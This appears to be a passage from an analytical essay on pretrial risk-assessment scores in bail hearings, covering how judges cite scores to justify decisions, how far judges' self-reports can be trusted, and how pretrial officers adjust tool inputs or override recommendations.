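This arguably does no harm, because it doesn't change anyone's bail. Judges also routinely cite supporting facts that didn't change their decision. A score that agrees with the decision is a real, if modest, reason for it, and a judge who says "despite the score" at least admits disagreeing with it.

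But the reasons a judge gives affect what happens after the decision, and citing a score could help judges defend their discretion even where a county introduced the tool to limit it. A defence lawyer who wants to challenge a detention order has to answer a "statistically validated" assessment as well as the judge's opinion of the charge. An appeal court reading the transcript may be unable to tell whether the score affected the decision, as in the sentencing appeals. People in the courtroom hear that a tool guides the decisions, which may make them less likely to ask how the judge actually decides.

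A score that a judge uses to justify a decision can also influence it. Hall might have released those defendants whatever the victim wanted, and used the score only to explain his decision. Or he might have been unwilling to release them without the score as cover, in which case the score changed the outcome and a trial of the score could detect the effect. His answer fits both possibilities, and Albright's results from Kentucky's bail reform are consistent with the second.

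Esthappan suggests analysing courtroom transcripts to study how scores affect decisions. This analysis would be most helpful within a randomised trial. If judges given the score printout gave different reasons but set the same bail as judges without it, researchers would know that judges used the score mainly to justify their decisions.

### How far to trust judges' accounts

A judge who says "I consider the score, but I make up my own mind" is describing how judges are generally supposed to use an advisory score under the law. Judges have reason to say this whether or not it's true, so it is weak evidence of what they do. Brown's account of skipping to the number and Hall's account of using the score as a justification are more convincing because neither makes the judge who gave it look good.

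Judges may also be bad at recognizing their own habits. Nine of the 15 judges in Pennsylvania told Pruss, without being asked, that judges don't like anyone telling them what to do. None of the nine thought this applied to them. Seven said their own sentencing was better than other judges'.

Estimates of how often judges follow a tool are also hard to interpret. In a 2019 national survey that Esthappan cites, 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial scores, and 79% said their decisions were always or often consistent with the recommendations. If the same judges answered both questions, at least 16% reported decisions that were often consistent with the recommendations, even though they didn't often agree with the scores. These judges may have deferred to the tool, or they may have released most people anyway while the tool usually recommended release.

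The same research team then interviewed judges in more depth for *The Intuitive-Override Model* (DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues). According to Esthappan, those judges valued the scores but doubted their accuracy, and decided case by case how to use them. The judges in the four courts said much the same, so Esthappan's group is less likely to have been unusual.

### Officers who change the advice before the judge sees it

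Judges who follow a tool's recommendation may unknowingly be following a pretrial officer's judgement. In *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) studied these officers, who interview defendants, fill in the risk factors and write the report for the judge. Riley interviewed 74 people, 48 of them in Virginia, and visited eight jurisdictions to shadow officers and attend bail hearings.

Virginia's pretrial tool uses some facts that officers have to interpret, such as whether the defendant has a job. One officer counted anyone who worked at least 20 hours a week as employed. A colleague in the same agency required 30 hours and didn't count odd jobs. A defendant who worked 25 hours a week could get a different score depending on which officer did the interview.

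Some officers adjusted these answers on purpose. When a defendant was close to the line between release and detention, one officer would "play with" the entries for employment and drug use to see whether the recommendation changed. It usually didn't, but when it did, the officer sometimes kept the more favourable answer, and the judge would have no way of knowing about the adjustment.

Officers can also override the recommendation openly by entering a different one with a written reason. State guidelines limit overrides to 15% of cases, but officers can get around the limit by leaving the recommendation unchanged and adding a note about aggravating or mitigating circumstances. Some officers thought people addicted to drugs were safer in jail than at home, although the tool predicts missed court dates and arrests rather than overdoses.

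Others wanted to avoid blame. One officer refused to recommend bond for people charged with rape, in case someone was released and committed another. The officer preferred to "let the judge override me", so that nobody could blame the pretrial agency. But a judge who also fears blame may be reluctant to release someone against the agency's advice. Each can then treat the other as responsible for the decision, and the person stays in jail even though the tool recommended release.

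These changes also make agreement rates harder to interpret. Suppose the tool recommends release for 100 people, the officers change 15 of those recommendations to detention, and the judge follows the officers every time. The judge agrees with every final report but with the tool in only 85% of cases. A researcher who had only the final reports would mistake the officers' influence for the tool's. The same caution applies to the agreement rates from the southeastern county described earlier, because officers made the recommendations there too.

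Riley didn't measure how often officers change the inputs or the advice, and the officers differed a lot. One thought nobody should override the tool, while another overrode it so often that the state asked about the overrides. The study included only one judge in Virginia, so it is better evidence of how human judgement enters the report than of how judges interpret the report.

Kentucky has removed some of this discretion by calculating PSA scores in state-run call centres without interviewing defendants, which leaves officers fewer answers to interpret. But its officers also write reports on defendants' finances, past conduct and drug or alcohol use, and Riley found that these reports still give them ample opportunity to persuade judges to depart from the tool. In another jurisdiction, where officers had no formal power to override the tool, the head of pretrial services brought cake to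 the judges' meetings and arranged for supervisors' written accounts to go into the case files.
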